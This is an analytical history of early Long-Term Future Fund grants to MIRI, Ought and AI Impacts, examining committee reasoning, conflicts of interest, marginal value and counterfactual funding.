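# Early Long-Term Future Fund grants to MIRI, Ought and AI Impacts

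## The fund, its new committee and the three organisations

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled money from many donors to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. It opened in February 2017 and closed in August 2026. Its last managers had decided to step back, and they explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they thought donors had trusted them in particular with the money.

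In November 2018 and April 2019, a volunteer committee new to the fund made small grants to AI safety organisations that already had staff, a track record and other funders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, received $90,000 over the two rounds, and Ought, a younger non-profit laboratory, received $60,000. The reports on the two rounds, *November 2018* by Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018) and EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), list no grant to AI Impacts, a small forecasting group that people often mention together with MIRI and Ought.

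### How EA Funds worked

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform launched on 28 February 2017 by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The other three funds covered global health, animal welfare and the movement itself. Donors picked a fund, and a manager who knew the field decided where the pooled money should go. CEA's *EA Funds* (2018) explains that a few specialists could do the research once so that every donor didn't have to repeat it. By the spring of 2017 the platform had received $672,925 from 403 donors, including $118,342 for the LTFF.

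The managers recommended grants to CEA, which held the donations and paid the recipients itself, according to the fund's first update (EA Funds, 2017). Before paying, CEA checked that the grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could carry out the payment. It sometimes refused a recommended grant. In the April 2019 round, for example, it did not approve $20,000 that the committee had recommended for work on preventing burnout.

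### The fund under Nick Beckstead

The fund's first manager was Nick Beckstead, whose main job was making grants on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety in this period. *AI Safety Literature Review* (2017), a donor's survey of the field, said the two roles together probably made Beckstead the most important funder of AI safety work, and raised concerns about the field depending so much on one person.

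Beckstead's first grant, in early 2017, went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new organisation that offers practical support to researchers on risks to humanity's survival. It had asked for $50,000. Beckstead gave it $14,838, all the fund then held, and found the rest elsewhere. More than a year passed before the next grant. In January 2018 Henry Stanley, a member of the movement, pointed out in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (2018) that the fund had $348,167 unspent. A commenter worked out that this was 95% of everything it had received, and another confirmed that CEA held the money as cash, earning nothing.

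That April, Beckstead told donors that the fund would make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations Beckstead already knew. It would not review unsolicited proposals from small new projects, because there was no time to vet them. Beckstead worried less about wasting money than about a badly chosen project representing important ideas poorly, or continuing after it had failed and keeping a better one from taking its place.

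The July 2018 round followed this plan and emptied the fund. The LTFF gave $917,002 to four organisations (Beckstead, 2018). MIRI received $488,994, or 53% of the total. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, received $174,021; CEA itself received $162,537, for a project to expand academic research on global priorities; and the careers charity 80,000 Hours received $91,450. Beckstead wrote one short explanation for both this fund and the community fund, which he also managed. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers, with some extra for MIRI, and referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for opinions on each recipient.

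Beckstead suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving their employees' time or making them more productive, such as through new electronics or childcare. The recipients could also raise salaries, or use the money differently if that seemed better. He suggested this partly because their work was "much less funding constrained than it used to be". MIRI's announcement of the grant somewhat supports this, since the same post announced a $1.02 million donation from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor.

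On 23 July, before the details were public, Evan Gaensbauer (2018) criticised Beckstead's two funds in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*. He wrote that the LTFF now held over $1 million, that CEA had repeatedly promised updates that did not come, and that the fund's web page warned donors that the manager tended to back newer organisations, while Beckstead now meant to back established ones. Gaensbauer urged people to stop donating until something changed. Beckstead replied that most of the grants worth making could go through Open Philanthropy, which had more money to give. He also said that the wording on the page had been a mistake and that the plan had never been to favour new organisations.

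After the write-up appeared, one anonymous critic complained that anybody with a passing knowledge of the movement could have written it in three minutes. That is harsh, but the write-up did not explain why MIRI, rather than another recipient, should get more than half the money. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), a later review, also found the write-ups of this period uninformative.

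In August CEA announced that Beckstead was leaving, and admitted that it had put the platform aside earlier in the year in favour of other projects. Beckstead said the original idea, to pay for good grants that Open Philanthropy could not make, had failed because there turned out to be few of them. He attributed this partly to the fast growth of Open Philanthropy's own spending in the area. CEA also gave up its early belief that the funds would greatly improve on the average donation in the movement. It now thought that donors who knew the field well could plausibly do better by themselves.

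Gaensbauer's post did not cause Beckstead's departure. Beckstead had told CEA in April that he was interested in stepping down, and the search for successors began in late May. However, CEA later said that donor feedback had inspired much of the reform that followed.

### The committee of 2018

CEA wanted successors who were respected in the movement, had some experience of funding at a moderate scale, and had time to make grants at least twice a year. In late October 2018, CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as the other four members. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, joined by Jonas Vollmer of the Effective Altruism Foundation.

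Fallshaw had co-founded the company Bellroy and helped build and host the movement's main discussion sites, and he split his time between Melbourne and MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Wage was a long-standing private donor who also sat on the committee of the movement-building fund. Habryka ran LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety publish and argue, and expected to give the fund three or four hours a week. Zhu had co-founded a software company. Toner, as far as Habryka knew, was at Georgetown University.

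CEA expected that five people could put in more hours than one, write fuller explanations and hear of more projects. They would also gain experience of making grants, which few people in the movement had. Because its members might deadlock, the committee considered approval voting, in which each member votes for every option they find acceptable. Grants were to follow a fixed calendar, in November, February and June, and CEA called the arrangement a pilot.

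Some donors doubted that the committee was as varied as CEA hoped. One assumed that most members lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and so knew the same people. Habryka disagreed, saying that CEA had chosen the members explicitly because their networks did not overlap, and that nobody else on the committee lived in the Bay Area full time. Wage, for instance, was mainly in Hong Kong.

That is a good answer about geography but a weaker one about independence, since people on three continents can still belong to one small movement. The chair had helped MIRI grow and worked there part-time, and MIRI was an obvious candidate for a grant. Fallshaw left the committee in mid-2019 and Wage took over as chair, according to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

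### What the three organisations were doing in 2018

MIRI was the largest group working only on the danger that AI might pose to humanity's survival. It spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to reach $3.5 million in 2019. Its best-known work was a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Standard theory treats an agent as separate from its world and able in principle to survey all of it, rather like a chess player looking at a board. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, is much smaller than that world, and may have to reason about itself. MIRI called the resulting problems embedded agency. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists one branch, embedded world-models, which is the study of how such an agent could represent a world when there is no sharp boundary between the two. An earlier result, logical induction, gave a way to assign sensible probabilities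 to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

In *2018 Update*, MIRI's director, Nate Soares (2018), described the aim of this work as "deconfusion", which meant reaching the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The work would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe system. Soares also announced new research, in which engineers wrote software to test the group's intuitions and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which machine-learning systems are usually trained. He gave few details because MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. Soares argued that researchers think more freely when they don't have to worry that an idea will help somebody build dangerous AI, and that half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders.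 He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved their money. MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff over 2018 and 2019, and its fundraising post in late 2018 reported two so far.

Ought worked on what it called factored cognition. In its *Progress update* (July 2018), Ought asked whether people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who does not know the whole. To find out whether a character in a story trusts her brother, for example, one person might check only what she tells him in the second paragraph, and another might compare two short answers without reading the story. If this works, people could supervise each small step, and machines could learn to take over the steps without anyone having to judge the whole chain of reasoning at once.

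Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) reports seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants, on an app called Mosaic. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and usually gave a participant 90 seconds per piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few. In a second experiment, Relay, people worked on mathematical puzzles one after another, for ten minutes each, and passed on their notes. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Ought called the experiments exploratory and drew almost no conclusions from them, which seems right, because they mostly taught the staff how to run such experiments. Recruitment was slow. Ought considered about 70 people to hire one research engineer, and about 60 for chief operating officer without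 filling the post. Its income included $225,000 over two years from the Future of Life Institute, another funder of AI safety research.

AI Impacts was much smaller. Katja Grace ran it, and its office had just moved from a spare room in Grace's house to the house of a colleague, Tegan McCaslin. It tried to forecast when AI would reach various abilities and whether progress would come in sudden jumps. Its best-known product was a survey of machine-learning researchers, published in full in *Viewpoint* (Grace and colleagues, 2018). The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, and a 50% chance that it would automate all human jobs within 120. These dates seem inconsistent, since a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Katja Grace on why expert opinion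 isn't a great guide*, Grace advised treating such guesses as weak evidence.

Grace (2018) reported in July that the survey was the sixteenth most discussed journal article of 2017. Grace also reported that AI Impacts had received $100,000 from Open Philanthropy for two years and $39,000 from another donor, and that it wanted both staff and money. AI Impacts also had a tie to MIRI. According to a later donation page, from about 2023, AI Impacts was doing its new work at MIRI and asked donors to make cheques out to MIRI.

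### Marginal value, room for more funding and counterfactuals

*AI Safety Literature Review* set out to compare each organisation's output with its budget, which gives the average value of its money. A donor deciding whether to give more needs to know what the extra money would achieve. In an invented example, a laboratory spends $1,000,000 a year and produces 20 useful results, at an average of $50,000 each. One strong candidate is waiting for a job there, and would cost $100,000 a year and add two results. After that hire, the laboratory could use more money only to buy better chairs.

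The marginal value of a donation is the good that the next dollar does. Here the first extra $100,000 buys two results and the second buys almost none. The average barely changes. The laboratory now produces 22 results for $1,200,000, or one for about $54,500, so it still looks like a good place to give. Room for more funding means the amount an organisation can use before each extra dollar achieves much less, here $100,000.

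The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. Suppose a foundation would have paid the new researcher if the donor had not. The donor's $100,000 then adds no results at the laboratory, but it leaves the foundation with $100,000 to spend elsewhere, and the donor's contribution is whatever that money achieves. If the foundation had a 50% chance of paying, the donor's expected contribution is one result at the laboratory plus half the value of whatever the foundation would achieve with the $100,000 it kept.

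## What the fund gave and the reasons it published

### November 2018

The new committee made its first grants about a month after CEA announced its members. It wanted to finish before giving season, the last weeks of the year when many people donate, so that donors could see what kind of project it liked. Applications closed on 24 November, and the fund's payout date was 30 November.

More than 50 smaller projects applied. Zhu and colleagues wrote that they would have been interested in giving them about $250,000, roughly twice the $120,000 in the fund, but did not have time to check many of the applications that looked promising. They gave away $95,500 and left the rest in the fund. MIRI received $40,000, Ought received $10,000, and three newer projects shared $45,500: a summer school on AI safety ($21,000), an online forecasting community ($20,000) and an informal meeting of safety researchers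 at a machine-learning conference (about $4,500).

The call for applications had asked mainly for small teams and individuals, but 52% of the money went to established organisations. The committee did not explain this, but lack of time is a likely reason. Habryka later estimated that checking an unfamiliar applicant properly took at least five extra hours and often ten. MIRI and Ought probably needed less checking because Open Philanthropy already funded them. The committee was also considering a similar split for the future. It expected to find about $800,000 worth of good smaller projects a year. If these made up 40% of its spending and established organisations the other 60%, it could give away about $2 million a year.

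The committee explained the MIRI grant in three sentences. It first said that MIRI wanted money for the research directions in its recent update, the post by Soares. The committee did not mention MIRI's new policy of privacy about its research, which was the main obstacle for any donor trying to judge the work. Soares had conceded that the case for MIRI's progress rested, for the moment, mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations.

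The committee also said it believed this was one promising approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It gave no reason for this belief.

The committee ended its explanation by citing MIRI's fundraising post, which was four days old on the payout date. According to the committee, MIRI thought it could use more money productively and had given examples from that year. This is accurate. MIRI (2018) wrote that unexpected donations had paid for higher salaries, a larger summer internship, a wider search for offices, and more workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, which had produced one full-time hire and about ten good candidates.

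But the committee left out figures from the same post that a donor would want next to those examples. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. It had already raised about $4.3 million in 2018 and held enough in reserve for roughly a year and a half. It was optimistic about finding good uses for another surplus, but said it could not promise to repeat the success of 2018. The $40,000 would cover about three days of its planned spending. All of the committee's evidence that MIRI could use the money well came from MIRI itself, and the committee included only the encouraging parts.

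The committee's explanation for Ought was one sentence longer. It described Ought as a non-profit that aimed to put ideas from alignment research into real-world applications. That description fits Ought's long-term hopes better than its exploratory experiments of 2018. Ought may have been partly responsible for the mismatch, since its staff admitted in its December update that they had explained the organisation poorly, including how far it was a research laboratory and how far it was aiming at a product.

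The committee also called the approach interesting and worth trying, and the team strong, again without giving reasons. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018), which explains a $525,000 grant made that May, gives several that the committee could have cited: few people were studying an important approach to safety, Ought's founder seemed ready to change plans that were not working, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI who advised Open Philanthropy, was excited about the project.

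The committee gave Ought a small grant because it thought Ought was shorter of suitable staff than of money, and this was the committee's best-supported claim. Open Philanthropy expected its own grant and one from Christiano to last Ought between one and three years in total, depending on how quickly it hired. Hiring was slow, and only four people had reached on-site interviews in the search for a chief operating officer.

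Finally, the committee said it partly wanted to show donors the type of organisation it was likely to fund in future. That is a sensible use of $10,000 in a round timed for giving season, since a small grant can serve as an example about as well as a large one. But this reason concerns the fund's donors and would have applied to any organisation the committee admired.

### April 2019 and the new way of voting

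Applications for the next round had been open for about a month when a donor unexpectedly gave the fund about $715,000, and the committee reopened them for another two weeks. The fund now had about $1.2 million, more than it had given away in its whole history.

The committee recommended $923,150 for 23 recipients, out of about 100 applications. CEA turned down the $20,000 burnout grant. Another grant, $28,000 to give copies of a novel to contestants at mathematics olympiads, was paid for by a private donor before CEA had decided on it. That left $875,150 for 21 recipients, according to EA Funds. Eighteen were individuals or particular projects, which received between $10,000 and $70,000 each. The other three received unrestricted grants, which they could spend on any of their work: $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and $50,000 each to MIRI and Ought. Established organisations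 therefore received 29% of the money, about half the share the committee had considered in November.

Habryka told donors that the committee first put every application into a spreadsheet, where each member, and the advisers Beckstead and Vollmer, could score it from −5 to +5. They scored mostly independently and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. Then they met by video to discuss every application with at least one supporter, followed up with references and interviews, and revised their scores. Almost every grant ended with a total score above 3 and at least two fairly strong supporters.

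Some members disliked this method, and Habryka thought it pushed them too far towards consensus. For example, suppose five people each give one project a 2, for a total of 10, while another project gets two 5s, a 0 and two −1s, for a total of 8. The first project wins, even though nobody is excited about it and two people think the second is outstanding.

About halfway through the month of review, the committee tried a different way of choosing grants. Each member proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and, separately, another 45%. Grants in a member's 15% went ahead mostly at that member's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The committee then added up the proposals from the 45% shares until the money ran out. With five members, the discretionary shares could take up to 75% of the budget, so this was a real move away from consensus. The new method gave roughly the same list as the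 old one, with one grant added and one dropped, and the committee used the new method.

The published report does not include scores or show which grants came from a member's discretionary share. If the budget was the full $1.2 million, one member's 15% share was about $180,000, more than enough for both the MIRI and Ought grants. Readers cannot tell whether the whole committee wanted these grants or one member did and nobody objected. The only clue is who wrote each explanation, since this was usually the member most in favor of the grant. Matt Wage wrote about Ought and Habryka wrote about MIRI.

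### Ought's second grant

Wage wrote that the reasons for funding Ought were largely the same as before, and reprinted the November text in full. The reprinted text included the explanation that Ought needed staff more than money, "so we are only making a small grant", even though the new grant was five times as large. Wage did not say whether hiring had become easier, or whether the fund still aimed to set an example for donors.

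The one new reason was that the fund wanted to help Ought find more funders, since Ought received almost all its money from only two sources and was trying to change that. Wage did not name the two sources, but they were almost certainly Open Philanthropy and Christiano.

This reason is stronger than it may look, because the two funders were not independent. Open Philanthropy had said that it trusted Christiano's judgement of Ought, so if Christiano had lost faith in the project, Ought might have lost both funders. An organisation in that position can benefit from another donor even when it has plenty of money, so the new reason does not contradict the old one about hiring.

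It explains little about the amount, though. Ought was soon spending about $1 million a year. At that rate, $10,000 is 1% of a year's costs and $50,000 is 5%, and Ought would depend on its two main funders in either case. That dependence changed little afterwards. In February 2020, Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in new donations, 92% of which came from Open Philanthropy ($2,593,333) and Christiano ($900,000).

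The more likely explanation for the increase is that the fund had ten times as much to spend. Ought's grant grew fivefold, but its share of the round fell from about 10% to about 6%. Perhaps the committee still considered $50,000 a small grant, in which case it could have explained that in one more sentence.

### Habryka's case for MIRI

Habryka's explanation differed in kind from the three sentences from November. He said that funders in the movement gave too little feedback, and that although he could have offered arguments for some grants that were easier to defend in public, he had tried to give the ones that had actually persuaded him. He saw MIRI as trying to join Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and John von Neumann in creating a piece of basic theory, in this case about intelligent agents. He thought it plausible that nobody could build a safe and very powerful AI without such a theory.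 He then offered five kinds of evidence that MIRI deserved support.

| Habryka's evidence | What an outsider could check | What an outsider had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI discovered logical induction, its method for handling uncertainty about mathematics | The mathematics, which MIRI had published | That this kind of theory helps to make AI safe |
| Its core staff worked on alignment when the work brought little money or status | MIRI's long history of work on the subject | That the same people would keep making good decisions |
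| It worked on side projects including LessWrong, CFAR and several popular books and essays on reasoning | That these existed and had an audience | That they were among the main reasons a community worried about human extinction existed |
| Many funders and advisers whom Habryka trusted supported it | Their names | Whether they had reached their opinions independently |
| Its staff were exceptionally competent | The public work of Edward Kmett, a prominent programmer whom it had just hired | That it had the most competent operations team Habryka had dealt with |

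Logical induction is the strongest item, because anyone with the training can read the proof. Habryka did not know whether the result would be useful, but it had surprised him, because he had been pessimistic about whether MIRI's methods could make progress at all. However, the result came from MIRI's older, public research, and the group was now asking donors to support new work that they could not see. Soares partly connected the two by warning that people who were not excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new research either. The old result is therefore a fair test of whether a donor shares MIRI's taste, but it cannot show whether the private work was going well.

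Habryka's argument about integrity mattered more than its place in the list suggests. MIRI's staff had worked on alignment when everything around them pulled them towards something else, and he took this as a sign that they would do the right thing in other cases too. He thought that even when MIRI did something strange and he could not see why it was good, MIRI would often be right, and that this was a reason to fund it without understanding the project. The argument suits an organisation that has just stopped publishing, because it gives donors a reason to keep supporting work they cannot inspect.

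A weakness of this reasoning is that people who stick with an unpopular idea for years may have unusual integrity or may just be stubborn, and outsiders can't always tell which until the results come in. Habryka also pointed out that by 2019 a person could work on alignment and have funding, status and a stable social life, so newer staff had never had to stick with an unpopular idea as the founders had.

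Habryka listed Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Future of Life Institute and the investor Jaan Tallinn among MIRI's funders, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its advisers. Their support is weaker evidence than support from as many independent sources would be, because these people and organisations moved in the same circles and could easily have relied on one another's opinions. Beckstead, of Open Philanthropy, could also score applications in this round.

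The committee's confidence in MIRI also affected at least $90,000 of other grants, if only through the plan for checking them. In the same round, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, whose work resembled MIRI's attempts at deconfusion. Zhu wrote that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three.

Neither the November nor the April explanation for MIRI mentions that Fallshaw, the committee's chair, worked part-time at MIRI's offices. Elsewhere in the report, however, Habryka disclosed that he was technically an employee of CFAR and that he shared a house with another recipient. Under the voting rules, members were to abstain when they had a conflict. Fallshaw may well have abstained, but donors had no way to know.

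Despite this praise, Habryka recommended only $50,000, because he thought MIRI's finances were solid and extra money would do less good there. This explanation was more candid than the one in November, when the committee only relayed MIRI's view that it could use more money.

The April explanation is much better than the November one, mainly because it shows what Habryka believed and how sure he was, so a reader can disagree with it. But most of what an outsider could verify concerned MIRI's past, and the case for its current research depended on trusting the people doing it.

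### AI Impacts

Neither round included a grant to AI Impacts. The closest was $30,000 in April 2019 to Tegan McCaslin, for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. McCaslin had worked for AI Impacts and housed its office, but she had recently left, and the fund meant the money to support her while she looked for a new place to work.

Habryka gave two reasons for the grant to McCaslin. First, he thought it was cheaper to help someone who had already shown skill and earned trust find the right job than to start with a stranger, who might need years to get to know the field. Second, salaries in the field had long been low, so people who left a job often had few savings and had to think about income straight away, when they should have been learning and trying out other organisations. He had read a little of McCaslin's research and found it promising, but said this was not why he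 recommended the grant. If she asked for more money in six months, he would want to read much more of her research first.

AI Impacts did not receive money through MIRI's grants either, as far as the accounts show. MIRI hosted AI Impacts, which was an independent group, but counted donations for it separately and left them out of MIRI's own fundraising total.

The fund did support AI Impacts later. Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) lists a $75,000 grant to the group, in a round of $394,200 for 12 recipients. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley who had just joined the committee, wrote the explanation. He said that the group's work had influenced his own views on how and when advanced AI would arrive, and that his collaborators often cited it. He thought many of its questions were fairly obvious and found it surprising that nobody else had looked into them.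 He attributed this partly to universities giving little reward for summarising existing evidence or crossing disciplines. As recent examples of the group's work, he mentioned a series of interviews about why AI might turn out well by default and continuing research on sudden jumps in technological progress.

Gleave also explained the amount, which nobody had done for Ought. The grant was about a fifth of AI Impacts' budget, and he did not expect further money to become much less useful soon. When the fund supported established organisations, he wrote, it often tried to pay a "fair share" of the budget, based on how much of the field's total funding it provided. This made it easier to coordinate with other donors and encouraged organisations to find several sources of income. Wage had raised the same concern about diversification, but Gleave added a rough rule for turning it into a sum. The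 fund cannot have applied the rule in this form to its earlier grants, because a fifth of MIRI's planned budget for 2019 would have been $960,000, more than the fund paid to all its grantees in April.

This time the committee disclosed a conflict of interest in the AI Impacts grant. Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, was announced as a fund manager at the same time as the grant, after a trial in July. She did not discuss or vote on it. Gleave likewise took no part in the decision on a $75,000 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a student. Even so, 38% of the round went to the two new managers' organisations, and the colleagues who decided on those grants were deciding at around the same time whether to work with Bergal and Gleave. Some donors had asked in a survey earlier that year how the fund dealt with conflicts of interest, and EA Funds was drafting a policy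 with stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances.

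## Whether small grants to funded organisations added anything

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI and Ought much more than the fund did. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, and committed $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it made another grant to MIRI in February 2019, shortly before the fund's second. That November, Open Philanthropy increased this grant to a total of $2,652,500 over two years. Ought received $525,000 in 2018 and then $1 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Open Philanthropy later gave it another $1,593,333.

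The fund's grants were also small compared with the recipients' spending. The table includes a third grant to MIRI, from April 2020. For November 2018, it uses the budgets planned for 2019. MIRI actually spent $6 million in 2019.

| Grant | Share of a year's budget | Days of spending covered | Reserves that winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, November 2018: $40,000 | 0.8% of $4.8 million | 3 | 1.5 years |
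| Ought, November 2018: $10,000 | 1% of $1 million | 4 | 0.5 years |
| MIRI, April 2019: $50,000 | 0.8% of $6 million | 3 | 1.5 years |
| Ought, April 2019: $50,000 | 5% of $1 million | 18 | 0.5 years |
| MIRI, April 2020: $100,000 | 1.5% of $6.8 million | 5 | 1.4 years |

A grant that is a small percentage of an organisation's budget can still do good, since $50,000 buys as much of a researcher's time at a large organisation as at a small one. But MIRI was very unlikely to cancel anything for lack of $50,000. The immediate effect was to extend its reserves of about 18 months by three days. Ought had smaller reserves, so 18 extra days mattered more to it, although its main difficulty was hiring.

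Some of the benefit may even have gone to Open Philanthropy. A committee set the size of Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI by combining its members' judgements. If those members considered how much MIRI had raised elsewhere, the fund's money slightly reduced the amount Open Philanthropy gave.

AI Impacts was small, but it wasn't short of money either. It spent only about $90,000 in 2018, so $50,000 would have paid for more than half a year at that rate. But it had just over $400,000, including $100,000 from Open Philanthropy, which was enough for more than a year even if it expanded its spending to about $360,000 a year as planned. The fund's $75,000 grant in September 2020 mattered more, because Open Philanthropy's next grant to AI Impacts was only $50,000.

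### Habryka's argument about MIRI

Habryka kept MIRI's grant to $50,000 because he expected extra money to do less good at an organisation with solid finances. He added in the April 2019 EA Funds report that he would have thought very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars to give away each year.

Habryka then argued against his own position. Funders in the movement usually gave to an organisation only when it could show room for more funding, or when money was its main obstacle. He thought this had helped many small organisations to start. However, it often meant comparing a donation to an organisation now with one to the same organisation earlier in its life, when donors need to compare it with a donation to someone else.

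That comparison could favour MIRI. Habryka expected impact to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, probably log-normal, in which a few projects achieve many times as much as a typical one. He also thought the value of extra money depended largely on things that stay the same as an organisation grows, such as its core staff, general philosophy and chosen problem. If so, the best organisations should receive much more money, even after they have taken their easiest opportunities.

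Whether this works depends on how quickly returns fall, which Habryka did not estimate. Suppose every doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good. If *B* is the budget and *a* measures the organisation's quality, the total good is *a* × ln(*B*) and the next dollar adds *a*/*B*. MIRI's planned budget of $4.8 million was 160 times the $30,000 that several independent researchers received in April, so MIRI would have to be 160 times as good as one of those researchers for its next dollar to achieve as much.

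If returns fall more slowly, so that total good grows with the square root of the budget, MIRI would have to be only about 13 times as good, rather than 160. Even if quality is heavy-tailed, with one standard deviation multiplying it by ten, about one organisation in seven is at least 13 times as good as the median, but only about one in 70 is at least 160 times as good.

The idea that a good organisation stays good is also doubtful. MIRI had just started new research and stopped publishing most of its results. In the same report, Habryka worried about CFAR because its early staff had left.

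Even if the argument for MIRI succeeds, it doesn't explain why the grant was $50,000. Under the first assumption above, another $450,000 would have reduced the value of MIRI's next dollar by less than 10%. The fund ended the round with roughly $300,000 unspent. If giving MIRI the first $50,000 was better than saving it, most of that $300,000 should probably have gone to MIRI too, and if it wasn't, MIRI should have received nothing. A grant in between needs some other justification, such as Gleave's later rule that the fund should pay a fair share of an organisation's costs.

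Habryka gave three reasons to resist the argument for giving more. One was that a heavy tail only helps donors who can tell which organisations are in it, and he had trouble judging how uncertain he should be. Suppose a donor's errors are as large as the real differences between organisations. An organisation that looks 100 times better than a typical one is then, as a best guess, only about 10 times better, because error accounts for half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Errors about MIRI were likely to be large, since outsiders could not read most of its new work.

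The value of exploration is a strong argument against small grants to MIRI. If donors can judge an approach only after people have worked on it for years, they should support many approaches and see what happens. MIRI's research would have continued without the fund's $50,000, and the results would mostly have stayed private, so the fund learned very little from the grant. By funding an untested researcher, it could at least have found out whether that person was any good.

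Habryka's last reason was that too much money can do harm. An organisation may hire too quickly or lose focus, its staff may compete for power, and people with bad motives may want to join. This is a sensible warning for a funder considering millions of dollars, but a $50,000 grant was not going to have these effects on MIRI.

Habryka ended by saying he was confused about the value of giving MIRI more money, which seems a fair description of where his argument stood. He said he would think about it before the next round.

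### Why CFAR received three times as much

Habryka recommended $150,000 for CFAR in the same round, although he had much more serious doubts about it. He believed its introductory workshops had done a lot of good by teaching people to reason together and drawing them into work on catastrophic risks. But all its founding staff had left, and the current staff did not seem eager to run more of these workshops or improve them. He also thought CFAR was struggling to attract talented people.

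Habryka was persuaded to support the grant because he thought there was a good chance that CFAR would otherwise have to lay off a large part of its staff, or do something else it could not reverse. CFAR had skipped its autumn 2018 fundraiser because it had made significant mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel it had set up, and did not want to ask the community for money before investigating those mistakes. The grant would keep CFAR going until the next round, when Habryka hoped to understand its future better.

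The grant to CFAR applies the idea of marginal value much better than the grant to MIRI does. A donor can think MIRI is the better organisation and still give to CFAR, because keeping a team together may achieve more than adding three days to a better team's reserves. The grant also allowed more time to make a decision, which is useful when the alternative is irreversible.

Still, the estimate of the danger to CFAR came from Habryka, who was technically a CFAR employee. Somebody else might also have funded CFAR. Later in 2019 the committee recommended another $150,000 for CFAR. CEA did not approve it, and a private donor paid instead.

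### What the critics counted

Gaensbauer, who had urged people to stop donating in July 2018, was much happier with the April 2019 round. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) had posted all 23 recommendations, worth $923,150, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He judged that neither individual donors nor a large funder like Open Philanthropy would have found or paid for 20 of them, worth $673,150, or 73% of the money. The other three grants were to MIRI, Ought and CFAR.

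At one point he gave $723,150 for the 20 recommendations and $200,000 for the three organisations, but the percentages beside them, 73% and 27%, match the correct figures of $673,150 and $250,000. He also wrote that everything except the $250,000 went to the kind of project that Open Philanthropy tends to fund. This was presumably a slip, since it contradicts his argument.

Gaensbauer also offered a more cautious count of 16 recommendations, worth $535,150, which leaves out four that several commenters had criticised as too uncertain. But a grant's riskiness doesn't show whether somebody else would have made it, and risky grants may be the least likely to find another donor.

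A larger weakness is that he sorted recipients by type, without evidence about what other donors would have done. Private donors ended up paying for two of his 20 recommendations, the novels for mathematics contestants and the work on burnout. CEA's programme of grants to individuals had considered paying for a third, a training camp for new AI safety researchers, before agreeing to leave it to the fund. And CFAR, which he counted as an exception, may have needed the fund more than many of the individuals did. His count is therefore a poor guide to which recipients other donors would have paid for, though it is a reasonable guide to which ones they could easily find.

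The donor who had surveyed AI safety organisations in 2017 made a related complaint at the end of 2019. The donor argued that individuals can judge large organisations that openly ask for money, and that many gave to the fund to reach smaller projects, so grants to large organisations were a mild "tax" on them. This donor had supported MIRI for many years but stopped in 2018 because MIRI no longer disclosed enough and already had a large budget and reserves. Anyone who did the same and gave to the fund instead was still supporting MIRI a little.

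### What else the money could have done

When Zhu and colleagues posted the November 2018 report on the forum, one commenter argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson from Open Philanthropy's wealth. The commenter said that established, low-risk organisations could get plenty of money and usually had more trouble with hiring or growing too fast, while small, unproven projects were short of money, advisers and people who could vouch for them. The commenter thought that the small projects clearly worth funding could alone use more than $1 million.

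One of the fund's managers basically agreed, and would have been comfortable giving small projects about $1 million using the fund's existing methods. Beyond that amount, the manager wanted other groups to start making grants or the fund to change how it worked.

In November, $250,000 worth of small projects interested the committee. If that includes the three it funded, about $204,500 went unfunded. The $50,000 for MIRI and Ought, together with the $24,500 left over, could have covered about 36% of that. The $50,000 alone would have paid for three more grants of the same average size as the three small ones.

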